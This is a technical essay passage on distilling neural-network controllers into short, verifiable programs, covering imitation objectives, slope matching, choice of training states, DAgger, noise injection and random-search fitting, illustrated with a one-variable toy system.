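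The method also needs a teacher with a value function, although Bastani and colleagues can substitute the logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to each action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues fitted about 40,000 small policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), but could use the weights with only some of their teachers. The weighted version gave the best results on Atari games, where they could use the weights.

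For continuous actions, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, measure an error by how much it raises the teacher's total cost. The teacher is an optimizer that steers a small car by planning several steps ahead. They fix the imitator's steering command as the first step of the plan, let the optimizer choose the rest, and record the increase in cost. For a small error δ, the increase is approximately ½Hδ², where H is the curvature of the cost.

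In a linear system with a quadratic cost, H is the same everywhere as long as no limit is active. The objective is then the squared action difference times a constant, so the extra computation has no benefit. The computation becomes useful when a limit, such as the maximum steering angle, is active.

This reasoning assumes that the teacher is optimal. Networks trained by reinforcement learning usually aren't, so an action that differs from the teacher's can be an improvement. Suppose the goal in the example is to keep the sum of x² over all steps small. Under the teacher, x shrinks by 30% per step, so the sum from x is x²/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96x². At x = 1, an action 0.2 weaker than the teacher's leads to 0.9 instead of 0.7 and raises the sum by 0.63, while an action 0.2 stronger leads to 0.5 and lowers the sum by 0.47. The squared action difference is 0.04 in both cases.

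If the search minimizes this cost on [−1, 1] instead of the action difference, it returns θ = −1.5. This program brings the state to zero faster than the teacher does, but it imitates the teacher poorly because its actions near zero are three times as large.

An engineer can also add the task reward to the imitation objective and choose its weight. With equal weights on the cost above and the squared action difference, the search returns θ = −1.26. Vu and colleagues use a weighted sum of this kind. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) replaces action matching with the immediate cost plus the estimated value of the next state. A controller fitted this way may perform well, but it isn't a reliable description of how the teacher acts.

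### Matching the slope

Two controllers can agree at every state in a data set and still respond differently when the state changes slightly. Slope matching adds a term for this:

$$(P(s) - \pi(s))^2 + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\partial P}{\partial s} - \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s} \right\rVert^2$$

λ sets how much the slopes count in the distance. For a linear program, ∂P/∂s is the list of coefficients. For the network, standard software can compute the slope exactly. The engineer can also estimate it without access to the network's weights, by querying the network at two nearby states and dividing the change in the action by the change in the state.

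Matching the teacher's slope as well as its action provides more information per state. With the cubic template θ₁x + θ₂x³, the teacher's action at x = 1 gives θ₁ + θ₂ = −1, and its slope there gives θ₁ + 3θ₂ = −2, so θ₁ = θ₂ = −0.5. One state is therefore enough for an exact fit, whereas matching actions alone takes two. When the template can't match the teacher exactly, the result depends heavily on the choice of state. For the linear template, matching the slope at x = 0 alone gives θ = −0.5, which is unsafe.

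The main argument for slope matching concerns errors that build up over a rollout. Let g be the gap between the program's state and the teacher's state after the same number of steps from the same start. In the example, the teacher's loop shrinks the gap by 30% per step, while the program's action error adds to it. If this error is at most ε at the teacher's states, and the slopes differ by at most σ, the error at the program's state is at most ε + σg. The next gap is therefore at most

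$$(0.7 + \sigma)\,g + \varepsilon$$

If σ is below 0.3, the gap never exceeds ε/(0.3 − σ). If σ is larger, the bound may grow without limit, no matter how small ε is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the program with θ = −0.8 violates it near x = ±1 and is still safe.

*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Its guarantee requires matching only the teacher's actions if the teacher's closed loop suppresses small disturbances very strongly. Otherwise, the imitator must also match the teacher's slopes, and sometimes higher derivatives. On simulated walking robots, imitators trained with the slope term on the teacher's runs alone nearly matched or beat methods that collect extra data on recovering from errors. Estimated slopes worked about as well as exact ones.

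Le Hellard, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues (2026) found support for the idea in *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies*, where they imitated a trajectory optimizer that computes slopes as a by-product. With the slope term, their imitator usually needed 5 to 10 times fewer example trajectories, and it learned to swing up a pendulum from only three. But each pass through the data took about twice as long, and they had to cut λ from 1 to 0.001 for a quadrotor. A simpler type of network remained unstable even with the slope term.

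Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, transferred slopes from a network trained on nearby goals to one trained on distant goals. Success rates rose from 40% to 57% on a task with two cubes and from 4% to 30% on one with three, but the method required significant extra computation.

All these experiments fitted neural networks, which can behave erratically between training states. A line with two coefficients can't, so the benefit is probably smaller for a short program. The extra computation is also much smaller, because a short program's slope is easy to write down.

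Slopes matter more if another component depends on them. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), the safety filter uses the derivative of the imitating controller rather than its output. An imitator with accurate actions but inaccurate slopes could cause errors in such a filter.

### Objectives for a proof and for a reader

If the program has to pass a verifier, the worst error is the most useful quantity to control, because the proof can use a bound on it. In the example, if the program's action is always within ε of the teacher's on [−1, 1], the next state has magnitude at most 0.7 + ε, so the interval is invariant when ε is at most 0.3.

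A low average error does not guarantee that a program is safe. For example, a program could copy the teacher except where |x| > 0.99, where its push is 0.7 too weak. Its mean squared error would be 0.0049, which is lower than any linear program can achieve, but from x = 1 the state would go to 1.4, 1.68, 1.88 and then 2.01, which is unsafe.

The worst-case argument has two weaknesses in practice. It requires a proof that the teacher is safe, which is usually missing when the teacher is a network. Also, the largest error in a sample of states may be well below the largest error over all states. The unsafe-state penalty tests the program directly, so it does not require a safe teacher and is the better guide when the network sometimes fails, as in Oscillator.

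If the program is meant to show how the network behaves, the objective should measure only how closely the two match. Penalties and reward terms change the coefficients for reasons unrelated to the network, so someone who took θ = −1.5 as a description of the network would greatly overestimate how strongly it reacts. An average error over typical states avoids this, and the plain norm keeps a few unusual states from distorting the formula.

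Readers also tend to interpret a coefficient as a sensitivity, meaning how much the action changes when the variable changes. The teacher's average slope on [−1, 1] is −1. The least-squares coefficient of −0.8 understates this slope, while matching slopes alone gives −1. For decision trees, value weighting makes the tree smaller and easier to read, but the tree may then misrepresent the network in states where the choice of action matters little.

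## Choosing the states on which they are compared

The mean squared error, the worst error and the other distances all combine differences over a set of states, and a different set can lead to a different program. At a single state x, the program u = θx matches the teacher exactly if θ = −0.5 − 0.5x². The least-squares fit on many states is the average of these values, with each state weighted by x²:

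$$\theta = -0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\sum x^4}{\sum x^2}$$

States far from zero require a strong push and count much more in the comparison than states near zero, which require only a weak one. This isn't a problem for the cubic template, because it can match the teacher everywhere.

### How a small error becomes a large one

The teacher's rollout from x = 1 goes through 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on. The action of the program with θ = −0.69 differs from the teacher's by 0.31 at the first of these states and by less than 0.05 at every later one, so on these states the program looks like a good copy with one flaw. But when the program controls the system, its first action takes the state to 1.01 instead of 0.7. Its action there differs from the teacher's by 0.32, which moves the state further from 0, where the difference is larger still. The program's rollout therefore never reaches the states where its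 actions are close to the teacher's.

The bound for slope matching used the error at the teacher's states. A simpler one uses the error at the program's states. Let x be the teacher's state, y the program's state after the same number of steps from the same start, and e(y) the difference between the program's action and the teacher's at y. The teacher's action would take y to 0.7y, so

$$x' = 0.7x, \qquad y' = 0.7y + e(y), \qquad y' - x' = 0.7\,(y - x) + e(y)$$

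Suppose e never exceeds ε in size on the states that the program visits. Each step then shrinks the old gap by 30% and adds at most ε, so after t steps the gap is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + 0.7 + 0.7^2 + \dots + 0.7^{t-1}) < \frac{\varepsilon}{0.3}$$

For θ = −0.8 and a start at 1, the largest difference along the program's rollout is 0.2, so the bound is 0.67. The largest actual gap is smaller, at 0.23, because the differences shrink and change sign during the rollout.

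The bound depends on how quickly the teacher's loop corrects a disturbance. If the loop shrank the state by only 1% per step, the gap could reach 100ε. The bound also requires the error on the states the program itself visits, and those states are unknown until the program exists.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives similar bounds for discrete actions, with a cost of at most 1 per step. If the imitator picks a different action from the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, its extra cost over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10. If ε is instead measured on the states the imitator visits, the extra cost is at most uTε, or 0.1u here, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. The value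 of u is small if the teacher recovers within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one mistake ruins the whole run.

### Four sources of states

The states can come from rollouts of the teacher, rollouts of the program, an even grid, or rollouts of the teacher with random noise added to its actions. The table gives the least-squares θ for each source, and its last column gives the distance from zero within which the program shrinks the state. This distance has to be at least 1 for the program to be safe from every start in [−1, 1].

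| Source of states | θ | State shrinks below |
|---|---|---|
| Long teacher rollouts, starts in [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.550 | 0.837 |
| Long teacher rollouts, starts in [−1, 1] | −0.701 | 1.001 |
| The program's own rollouts, starts in [−1, 1] | −0.75 | 1.05 |
| Even grid on [−1, 1] | −0.8 | 1.095 |
| Long teacher rollouts with noise up to ±0.3 | −0.576 | 0.867 |
| Long teacher rollouts with noise up to ±0.6 | −0.805 | 1.100 |

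Fitting a program only on states that the teacher visits is called *behavior cloning*. In the example, a teacher rollout from x₀ visits x₀, 0.7x₀, 0.49x₀ and so on. Their squares sum to x₀²/0.51, and their fourth powers to x₀⁴/0.7599. For starts spread evenly over [−0.5, 0.5], the average of x₀² is 1/12 and the average of x₀⁴ is 1/80, which gives θ ≈ −0.550.

On [−0.5, 0.5], this program's actions are within 0.0375 of the teacher's. If that were true everywhere, its states would stay within 0.125 of the teacher's. But if the state starts at 0.9, it goes to 0.950, 1.045, 1.250, 1.790 and then 4.03, which is unsafe. The difference in action is already 0.32 at 0.9, and it reaches 2.8 at 1.790.

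Starting the teacher's rollouts anywhere in [−1, 1] is barely enough to make the program safe. With θ = −0.701, the state goes from 1 to 0.9987, a margin of about a tenth of a percent. Fitting to the starting states alone would give θ = −0.8, the same as an even grid. But a teacher that controls the system well produces little data on the states where good control matters most, because each further step of its rollouts adds states closer to zero, which weakens the fitted push.

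An even grid avoids this because it gives the edge of the region as many states as the center. It also keeps the fit simple, since the states don't depend on θ. Its main drawback is its size, because ten values per variable make 100 states for the pendulum but 10¹⁸ for the 18-variable benchmark of Zhu and colleagues. Random points in the same region can be fewer, but they leave large gaps. Either way, many of the points combine values that never occur together in operation. If the program can't match the teacher everywhere, fitting these points makes it less accurate on the states that rollouts do reach.

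If the number of reachable states is finite and small, the program and the network can be compared on all of them, without sampling. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) turned a network into a list of logical rules for a game with two rooms, a key and a door. Garrido-Merchán recorded the network's action in each of the game's 16,944 reachable states, so the disagreement between the rules and the network is known exactly. The pendulum's state is continuous, so its states cannot all be listed.

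### Running the program and asking the teacher

The most direct way to find out where a program goes is to run it. Ross and colleagues turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the teacher and record each state together with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a program to these pairs.
3. Run the program and record the states that it visits.
4. Query the teacher for its action at each of these states.
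5. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new program to all of them, and go back to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the program that does best in a separate test.

Suppose the first data set in the example is 100 long teacher rollouts that start in [−0.5, 0.5]. The first program has θ = −0.55, and its run from 0.9 fails at step 5. At the five earlier states, the teacher would have pushed much harder. Adding these states to the data, each paired with the teacher's action, changes θ to −0.856. The next run from 0.9 is safe, and adding its states changes θ only slightly, to −0.853.

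Five states can outweigh 100 rollouts because almost all the states in those rollouts are close to zero. That extra weight helps here, but it can also let failed runs dominate the fit. A refit on the five states alone gives θ ≈ −1.515. The state 1.790 has 42% of the weight, and matching the teacher there would take θ = −2.10. The resulting program is safe from every start in [−1, 1], but near zero it pushes three times as hard as the teacher because it was fitted to states that a working controller never visits. Adding the unsafe state 4.03 would give θ ≈ −6.4, and that program takes the state from 1 to about −4.7 in one step.

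The result also depends on how much data was collected before the failure. With 10 teacher rollouts instead of 100, the same failed run moves θ to −1.34. With 1000, it moves θ only to −0.593, and the next run from 0.9 fails again. One remedy is to stop recording when the state leaves the region the program has to handle. If recording stops at the edge of [−1, 1], only 0.9 and 0.950 remain from the failed run, and a refit on these two gives θ = −0.929.

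Ross and colleagues instead propose letting the teacher choose some of the actions during step 3, and reducing its share each round, so that early programs don't stray as far. They report, however, that handing all control to the program after the first round often works best in practice.

Failed runs cause another problem when the teacher is a real network. They may reach states the network never met in training, where its actions may not be worth copying. DAgger relies on the teacher knowing how to recover, and querying it doesn't show whether it does. On the other hand, querying a network takes little compute, and a network avoids a difficulty that human teachers have. Wang and Kantor (2026) point out in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that people find it hard to give good corrections while control keeps switching between them and the imitator.

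DAgger guarantees that if the loss is strongly convex and each round has unlimited data, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the programs has a loss on its own states of at most ε_N plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single program in the sketch on the states from all the rounds. For a large network ε_N may be close to zero, but for a program with one or two numbers it usually isn't. The average includes states from failed runs, so bad early programs weaken the guarantee.

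In the example, repeatedly refitting the program on its own rollouts from [−1, 1] settles at θ ≈ −0.75, a stronger push than the −0.701 from the teacher's rollouts. The program moves the state from the edge toward zero more slowly than the teacher does, so its rollouts contain more states far from zero, which require a stronger push.

### Two variants for programs

Verma and colleagues adapted DAgger for their race car and called the step that adds new data *input augmentation*. The network first drives one lap while the simulator records the sensor readings and the network's actions. The search builds a pool of programs that act like the network, tries them on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward. In each round, the current program drives a lap, the network supplies the action it would have taken for each reading, and these pairs are added to the data. The search then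 looks among similar programs for the one closest to the network on all the data. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

The extra laps are included because a candidate program may steer toward a wall. The network never does, so its own laps contain no example of how to steer away from one. Without the extra laps, the search found no program that could finish a lap.

DAgger is used to find the closest imitation, while Verma and colleagues want the highest reward and use the network only to guide the search. Their search ends when it finds a program that imitates the network more closely but drives worse.

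Zhu and colleagues start their search with every parameter at zero. At each step, the search makes two slightly different versions of the current program, runs both from sampled starts, and scores them on these new rollouts. It then moves the parameters toward the better version and discards the states instead of keeping a data set. This prevents an early failure from distorting the final fit, which can happen in DAgger, but every step needs new simulations and new queries to the network.

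At first, most of these rollouts may fail, because θ = 0 means no control in the example. In that case, the penalty for unsafe states affects the search more than imitation does.

The search on fresh rollouts also has a slightly different goal from DAgger. DAgger treats the recorded states as fixed when it refits, while a search on fresh rollouts accounts for how changing θ changes the later states. For rollouts from x = 1 alone, repeated refitting settles at θ ≈ −0.88, while the lowest total squared difference over fresh rollouts is at θ ≈ −0.90. The stronger push brings the state to zero sooner, and at zero all the programs agree with the teacher. The effect is small here, but a program can improve its score this way by avoiding the states where it imitates badly. Another disadvantage, which Ross and colleagues note, is that the fresh-rollout objective isn't convex even when the loss at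 each state is. DAgger instead solves a series of ordinary fitting problems.

There is good evidence that program rollouts matter most when the imitator can't match the teacher. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies teachers that see the full state and imitators that see only part of it. In its experiments, the error of behavior cloning grew strongly with the length of the run, and DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with imitators that could match their teachers, had found little growth. This suggests that the mismatch causes more of the growth than a lack of data does. Kohler and colleagues also got better small programs from DAgger than from cloning.

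Theory supports the same conclusion. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) cites a proof that, for an imitator that can't match its teacher, the error of any method without interaction depends on how well the recorded data covers the relevant states. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an imitator has to make some mistakes, and that only interaction can show which ones seriously hurt performance. The paper studies a different method, which learns a reward from demonstrations and trains the imitator starting from chosen states. It proves that it helps to include states that good policies available to the imitator would visit, as well as those the teacher visits. For a short program, this means sampling the states that the best program in the sketch would visit. Nobody knows that program in advance, but the rollouts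 of successive candidates are a reasonable guide to those states.

### How fast the error can grow

The T²ε bound counts wrong actions, so it is of little use when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that the continuous case can be much worse. They construct tasks in which the imitator's closed-loop error over H steps is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the teacher's data. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The growth stops only at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is.

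These tasks look harmless because the teacher and the system are smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out exponentially, both under the teacher and with no control. The imitator is also smooth and deterministic, and is learned only from the teacher's runs, without knowledge of the dynamics. The result holds for every learning method that returns such an imitator.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own teacher. Both teachers produce the same data, but each would destabilize the other's system. A simpler system with one variable shows the idea:

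$$x' = \xi\rho x + u$$

Here ρ is a known number above 1, and ξ is either 1 or −1, but the learner doesn't know which. With the program u = kx, each step multiplies the size of the state by |k + ρ| in one case and |k − ρ| in the other. For any k, at least one of these factors is no smaller than ρ, so a small initial error grows exponentially in at least one system. Data from the teacher doesn't help if the teacher keeps the state at zero, because the two systems then look identical.

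Simchowitz and colleagues also trained imitators on a system built for their proof. During training, the error on held-out teacher data fell while the closed-loop error rose, so selecting by held-out error alone would have kept the wrong imitator.

If the system is unstable without control, as the pendulum and the example are, the error can double at every step, and no method that learns only from the teacher's runs can avoid this in the worst case. But the theorem requires many state variables. It needs at least 43 for a horizon of 100 steps, and with 18 it covers only four steps. It therefore does not establish a limit for any of the benchmarks of Zhu and colleagues.

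Two of the assumptions fail when an engineer can query the teacher and run a simulator. First, the data doesn't have to come from the teacher's runs, because the network will return an action for any state the program reaches. Second, the dynamics are known. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knows the dynamics can consider only imitators that stabilize the system, which prevents the exponential growth, although the search may be slow. Requiring a safety proof restricts the choice of imitators in a similar way.

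The remaining assumption holds, because a polynomial program is smooth and deterministic. The result therefore applies in full to an engineer who has only recordings of the teacher and no model of the system. Some of the danger returns if the simulator is inaccurate, because a program that is stable in the simulator may be unstable in the real system.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that behavior cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the teacher's loop is stable and its states are spread out smoothly instead of lying along a few narrow paths. But the theorem also requires the error on the teacher's data to be below a threshold, which a short program may not reach.

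### Adding noise to the teacher

Adding noise to the teacher's actions is a simple way to spread the states out. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) run the teacher and record its intended action at each state, but apply that action plus a random push to the system. The noise moves the state off the teacher's usual path, and the recorded action shows how the teacher would correct this. Some runs have no noise, so that the data also covers the usual path. This method collects data only once and doesn't require running the imitator.

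Adding noise to the actions works because a program's mistakes reach the system only through its actions, so they push the state in the same directions as the noise does. Noise also spreads the states most in the directions in which errors grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when half of the runs are noisy, the imitator's squared error over a run is at most proportional to the number of steps times its squared error on the data. The error therefore no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is unstable without control. The proof requires the system to be stable under the teacher's control, the dynamics and policies to be smooth, and the noise to be below a certain size.

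In experiments with simulated robots, adding noise to the actions worked about as well as DAgger on a two-legged runner. On a humanoid, noise was more reliable, because the poor runs of early imitators sometimes hurt DAgger's results. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one was disastrous. The share of runs without noise mattered little once there were enough noisy ones. Increasing the size of the noise helped up to a point.

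Zhang and colleagues also studied *action chunking*, in which the imitator selects several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between. This prevents exponential growth in the error only if the system is stable without control, so it does not help with balancing an upright pendulum.

The example shows how much the noise level matters for a program that can't match its teacher. If the noise w is uniform between −a and a, the teacher's loop becomes x′ = 0.7x + w. After many steps, the average of x² is about 0.654a² and the average of x⁴ is about 1.106a⁴, so the least-squares fit is θ ≈ −0.5 − 0.846a². With a = 0.3, θ is −0.576, and the program still fails when started from 0.9. Noise of this size can push the state as far as 1, but the state's typical distance from zero is only 0.24. The program is safe from every start in [−1, 1] only if a is at least about 0.49.

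The noise also has an upper limit. By the same sum as before, it can push the state as far as a/0.3, so the teacher is guaranteed to stay safe only if a is at most 0.6. On a real machine, this leaves a narrow range in which the noise is strong enough to help but not dangerous. In a simulator, an unsafe run does no harm, but it can distort the fit as a failed run in DAgger does.

An older method called DART measures how the imitator's actions differ from the teacher's and gives the noise the same pattern across the actuators. The noise's overall size depends on a guess at the imitator's final error, which usually takes several attempts to get right. Wang and Kantor estimate that error in simulation from the imitator's predictions. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a lever in a cluttered engine room, their method did as well as the best noise level found by trial and error.

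A short program's errors are easy to compute, but they can be misleading if they are measured on too narrow a set of states. With θ = −0.55, the program differs from the teacher by at most 0.0375 on [−0.5, 0.5]. Noise of that size would move the state by at most 0.125 and never bring it near 0.9, where the difference is 0.32. A single run of the program from 0.9 reveals the problem, so even an engineer who fits on noisy teacher data should run the program from the edges of the start set.

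## Searching for the numbers

After choosing a template, a distance and a set of states, the engineer still has to find the parameters. Some choices lead to equations that a computer solves exactly in seconds or less, while others require trial and error in a simulator.

### When the answer is a formula

The easy case requires states that do not depend on θ, such as those from a grid or recorded data, and a template that is linear in its parameters. In such a template, the action is a sum of terms, each of which is one parameter times a quantity computed from the state. The cubic θ₁x + θ₂x³ is linear in its parameters even though it is not linear in x, because x³ is a known number once x is known.

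Write φⱼ(s) for the quantity that θⱼ multiplies. *Least squares* minimizes the total squared difference from the teacher over the states sᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to each parameter to zero gives one linear equation per parameter:

$$\sum_k \Big(\sum_i \varphi_j(s_i)\,\varphi_k(s_i)\Big)\,\theta_k = \sum_i \varphi_j(s_i)\,\pi(s_i)$$

If the states are spread evenly over [−1, 1], dividing by their number turns the sums into the averages 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7 from before. The linear template has a single equation, θ/3 = −4/15, so θ = −0.8. The cubic template has two:

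$$\frac{\theta_1}{3} + \frac{\theta_2}{5} = -\frac{4}{15}, \qquad \frac{\theta_1}{5} + \frac{\theta_2}{7} = -\frac{6}{35}$$

Their only solution is θ₁ = θ₂ = −0.5, which is the teacher itself.

The method queries the teacher once per state, however many parameters there are. With 100,000 states and the 969 parameters of a full cubic in 16 variables, building the equations requires around 10¹¹ multiplications, which takes a few seconds on a desktop computer. Slope matching, weighted states and each refit in DAgger produce the same kind of equations. Minimizing the mean absolute error or the worst error on a fixed set of states is instead a linear programming problem, which standard solvers also solve exactly.

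Some templates aren't linear in their parameters as written. In a PID controller with a blank target, for example, the target multiplies two of the coefficients. The engineer can replace the product (c₁ + 5c₂) × target with a separate constant, fit that, and then divide by c₁ + 5c₂ to recover the target. If some terms are redundant, as with the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, the equations have many solutions. Adding a small penalty on the size of the parameters singles one out.

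### What rules out a formula

Zhu and colleagues' objective scores each program on its own rollouts, so the states change with θ. Starting from x = 1, the example's state is 1.7 + θ after one step. It is a polynomial in θ of degree 3 after two steps, 9 after three, and 81 after five. The squared differences have even higher degrees, and a polynomial of such high degree can have many peaks and valleys.

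The penalty for unsafe states adds jumps to the score. A tiny change in θ can push one more state past |x| = 2, which lowers the score by almost MAX.

Clipping makes the imitation error flat over some ranges of the program's numbers. If the actuator in the example is limited to [−1, 1], every program with θ ≤ −1 outputs −1 at x = 1, so all of them have the same error at that state. With discrete actions, the error is flat almost everywhere because a small change in the numbers usually leaves the action unchanged. A logic solver can sometimes find the numbers in that case instead.

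### Algorithm 1

Zhu and colleagues use a random search that needs only the scores of complete rollouts. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Set every parameter to zero.
2. Draw a random direction δ, with one normally distributed number per parameter.
3. Run the program with parameters θ + νδ from sampled start states, where ν is a small positive number.
4. Run the program with parameters θ − νδ in the same way.
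5. Query the teacher at the visited states, compute the total scores d₊ and d₋ of the two programs, and update θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{d_+ - d_-}{\nu}\,\delta$$

6. Go back to step 2 unless θ has stopped changing.

Each step moves θ along δ or in the opposite direction, depending on which of the two nudged programs scores better. A larger difference in scores gives a longer step, and the learning rate α scales the length of every step.

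An iteration with m rollouts of T steps in each direction takes about 2mT teacher queries. For example, ten rollouts of 200 steps in each direction take 4,000 queries per iteration, or 4 million over 1,000 iterations, while an even grid of 1,000 states takes 1,000 queries in total. Each query runs the whole network, and queries took up most of the running time in the simpler benchmarks.

### Three steps by hand

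The search is easiest to follow on a problem with a known answer. In this example, the states are fixed and evenly spread over [−1, 1], and each program's score is its negative mean squared error. The settings are ν = 0.1 and α = 0.5, and δ is always 1 instead of random.

At θ = 0, the two nudged programs have θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1. Their scores are −0.2757 and −0.1690, a difference of −0.1067. Dividing this by 0.1 and multiplying by 0.5 gives a step of −0.533.

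| Iteration | θ before | Score at θ + 0.1 | Score at θ − 0.1 | Step | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.2757 | −0.1690 | −0.533 | −0.533 |
| 2 | −0.533 | −0.0505 | −0.0150 | −0.178 | −0.711 |
| 3 | −0.711 | −0.0176 | −0.0058 | −0.059 | −0.770 |

Every step removes two thirds of the remaining distance to −0.8, the least-squares answer.

With a random δ, progress is less regular. Only the size of δ matters, because changing its sign just swaps the two programs. Each step multiplies the distance to −0.8 by 1 − ⅔δ². If |δ| is above 1.73, which happens about 8% of the time, the step moves θ further from −0.8. Most runs still approach −0.8, but the rare large draws increase the distance so much that the squared distance, averaged over all possible runs, never shrinks. With α = 0.25, this average shrinks by a third per iteration.

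More parameters slow the search because a random direction in a large space is mostly irrelevant to the remaining error. In the best case, where the objective curves equally in all directions and the learning rate is ideal, one iteration multiplies the average squared distance to the optimum by 1 − 1/(p + 2) for p parameters. Reducing the distance to 1% of its starting value then takes about 23 iterations for one parameter, 190 for the 19 parameters of the largest linear template in the 2019 benchmarks, and 12,300 for the 1,330 parameters of a full cubic in the same variables.

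### Is the estimated slope unbiased?

The two nudged programs lie 2νδ apart, so the usual estimate of the slope divides the difference in scores by 2ν. Algorithm 1 divides by ν, which doubles the estimate. In the first iteration above, the true slope is −0.533 and the algorithm's value is −1.067. Halving the learning rate cancels the factor exactly, but someone who copies a learning rate from software that divides by 2ν will take steps twice as large as intended. In the example, this doubling is the difference between α = 0.25, which works well, and α = 0.5, which makes no progress on average.

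Zhu and colleagues also call the update an unbiased estimator of the gradient, which would mean that its average over random directions equals the true slope. Apart from the factor of two, this holds only for a smoothed objective, which replaces the score at θ with the average score of programs scattered randomly around θ at a typical distance of ν. Mania and colleagues, whose method Zhu and colleagues build on, mention the smoothing but also leave out the factor of two.

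The distinction has no effect for squared error on fixed states, because smoothing a quadratic curve only adds a constant. It is essential for the unsafe-state penalty, which is flat on both sides of each jump, so its true slope is zero almost everywhere and does not show which direction is safer. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) works through a function that jumps from 0 to 1. The exact slope is zero at every sampled point, but the smoothed function rises steadily, and estimates from sampled scores reflect that rise. The penalty can guide the search only because the slope estimate is biased with respect to the original objective.

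### When both nudged programs fail

The hand calculation avoided rollouts. This one starts every rollout at x = 1, with θ = 0 and the same ν, α and δ, and adds up the squared differences as Zhu and colleagues do. The state goes to 1.8 and then 5.26 with θ = 0.1, and to 1.6 and then 3.81 with θ = −0.1. Both programs become unsafe at step 2 and stay unsafe, so their penalties cancel and the size of MAX doesn't affect this update to θ.

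The only remaining guidance comes from the two safe states of each rollout. The squared differences there add up to 17.18 for θ = 0.1 and to 8.04 for θ = −0.1. The second program is better, so the search moves in the right direction, but the step is

$$0.5 \times \frac{-17.18 + 8.04}{0.1} \approx -45.7$$

A program with θ = −45.7 sends the state from 1 to −44 in one step. Both neighboring programs also fail immediately, so x = 1 is the only safe state. The next search step moves θ to +43.7 and the one after that returns it to −45.7, so the search alternates between these two useless programs forever.

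Penalties that don't cancel can also move the search by large amounts. In a two-step rollout from x = 1, the program with θ = −0.3 ends in an unsafe state and the one with θ = −0.5 does not. If MAX is 1,000, this single penalty moves a search at θ = −0.4 by −5,000. Reducing ν makes such moves rarer but larger, because the same penalty is divided by a smaller number.

Several changes help:

- **A better start.** Least squares on a grid gives θ = −0.8, and from there both nudged programs are safe. The learning rate still has to be much smaller than 0.5, because the program with θ = −0.7 holds the state at 1 and accumulates error at every step. With 20-step rollouts, the next update would take θ to about −10.
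- **Shorter rollouts.** If each rollout consists only of its start state and the starts cover [−1, 1], the search is back at the fixed-state problem and converges to −0.8. The engineer can then lengthen the rollouts gradually. Short rollouts miss slow failures, so the last rounds need long ones.
- **Smaller start sets.** With no control at all, a rollout from 0.25 stays safe for six steps, compared with one step from x = 1. A program fitted only near zero pushes too weakly further out, so the engineer has to widen the start set again afterwards.
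- **More directions.** Averaging the updates from several random directions reduces the effect of any one unlucky draw, at the price of two more batches of rollouts per direction.

Both nudged programs should also start from the same states. Suppose the search is at θ = −0.8 and scores each program on a single state. At x = 1, the squared errors of −0.7 and −0.9 are 0.09 and 0.01, so −0.9 is better there. But if the search scores −0.7 at x = 0.2 and −0.9 at x = 1, the errors are 0.0013 and 0.01, and θ moves toward the edge of the safe range. *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) recommends giving both rollouts of a pair the same random seed for this reason. Its search starts from trained policies, and it reports slightly better results when the step size and the nudges shrink over time.

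### Augmented random search

Mania and colleagues developed augmented random search, a more robust version of the same search. It scales the state variables and changes the update in two ways.

One remedy for steps like −45.7 is to divide each step by the standard deviation of all the scores in that iteration. With a single direction and δ = 1, the difference between two scores is always twice their standard deviation, so every step has length 2α. With α = 0.05 and 20-step rollouts from x = 1, θ moves from 0 to −0.1, −0.2 and so on, and after nine steps reaches −0.9, close to the best value for these rollouts. It then alternates between −0.9 and −1.0 until the learning rate is reduced. The penalties now help, because a program that fails later spends fewer steps in unsafe states and scores better. Mania and colleagues found that on a simulated humanoid, unscaled steps would have been a thousand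 times longer by iteration 300 than at the beginning.

The other change is to discard the worst directions. The search ranks each direction by the better of its two scores and averages only the top few. Directions in which both nudged programs fail early rank last and no longer affect θ. This cut the practice runs needed from 89,600 to 24,000 for a two-legged walker, and from about 60,500 to 20,800 for a four-legged robot. Mania and colleagues offer an intuition for why discarding directions works, but no theory.

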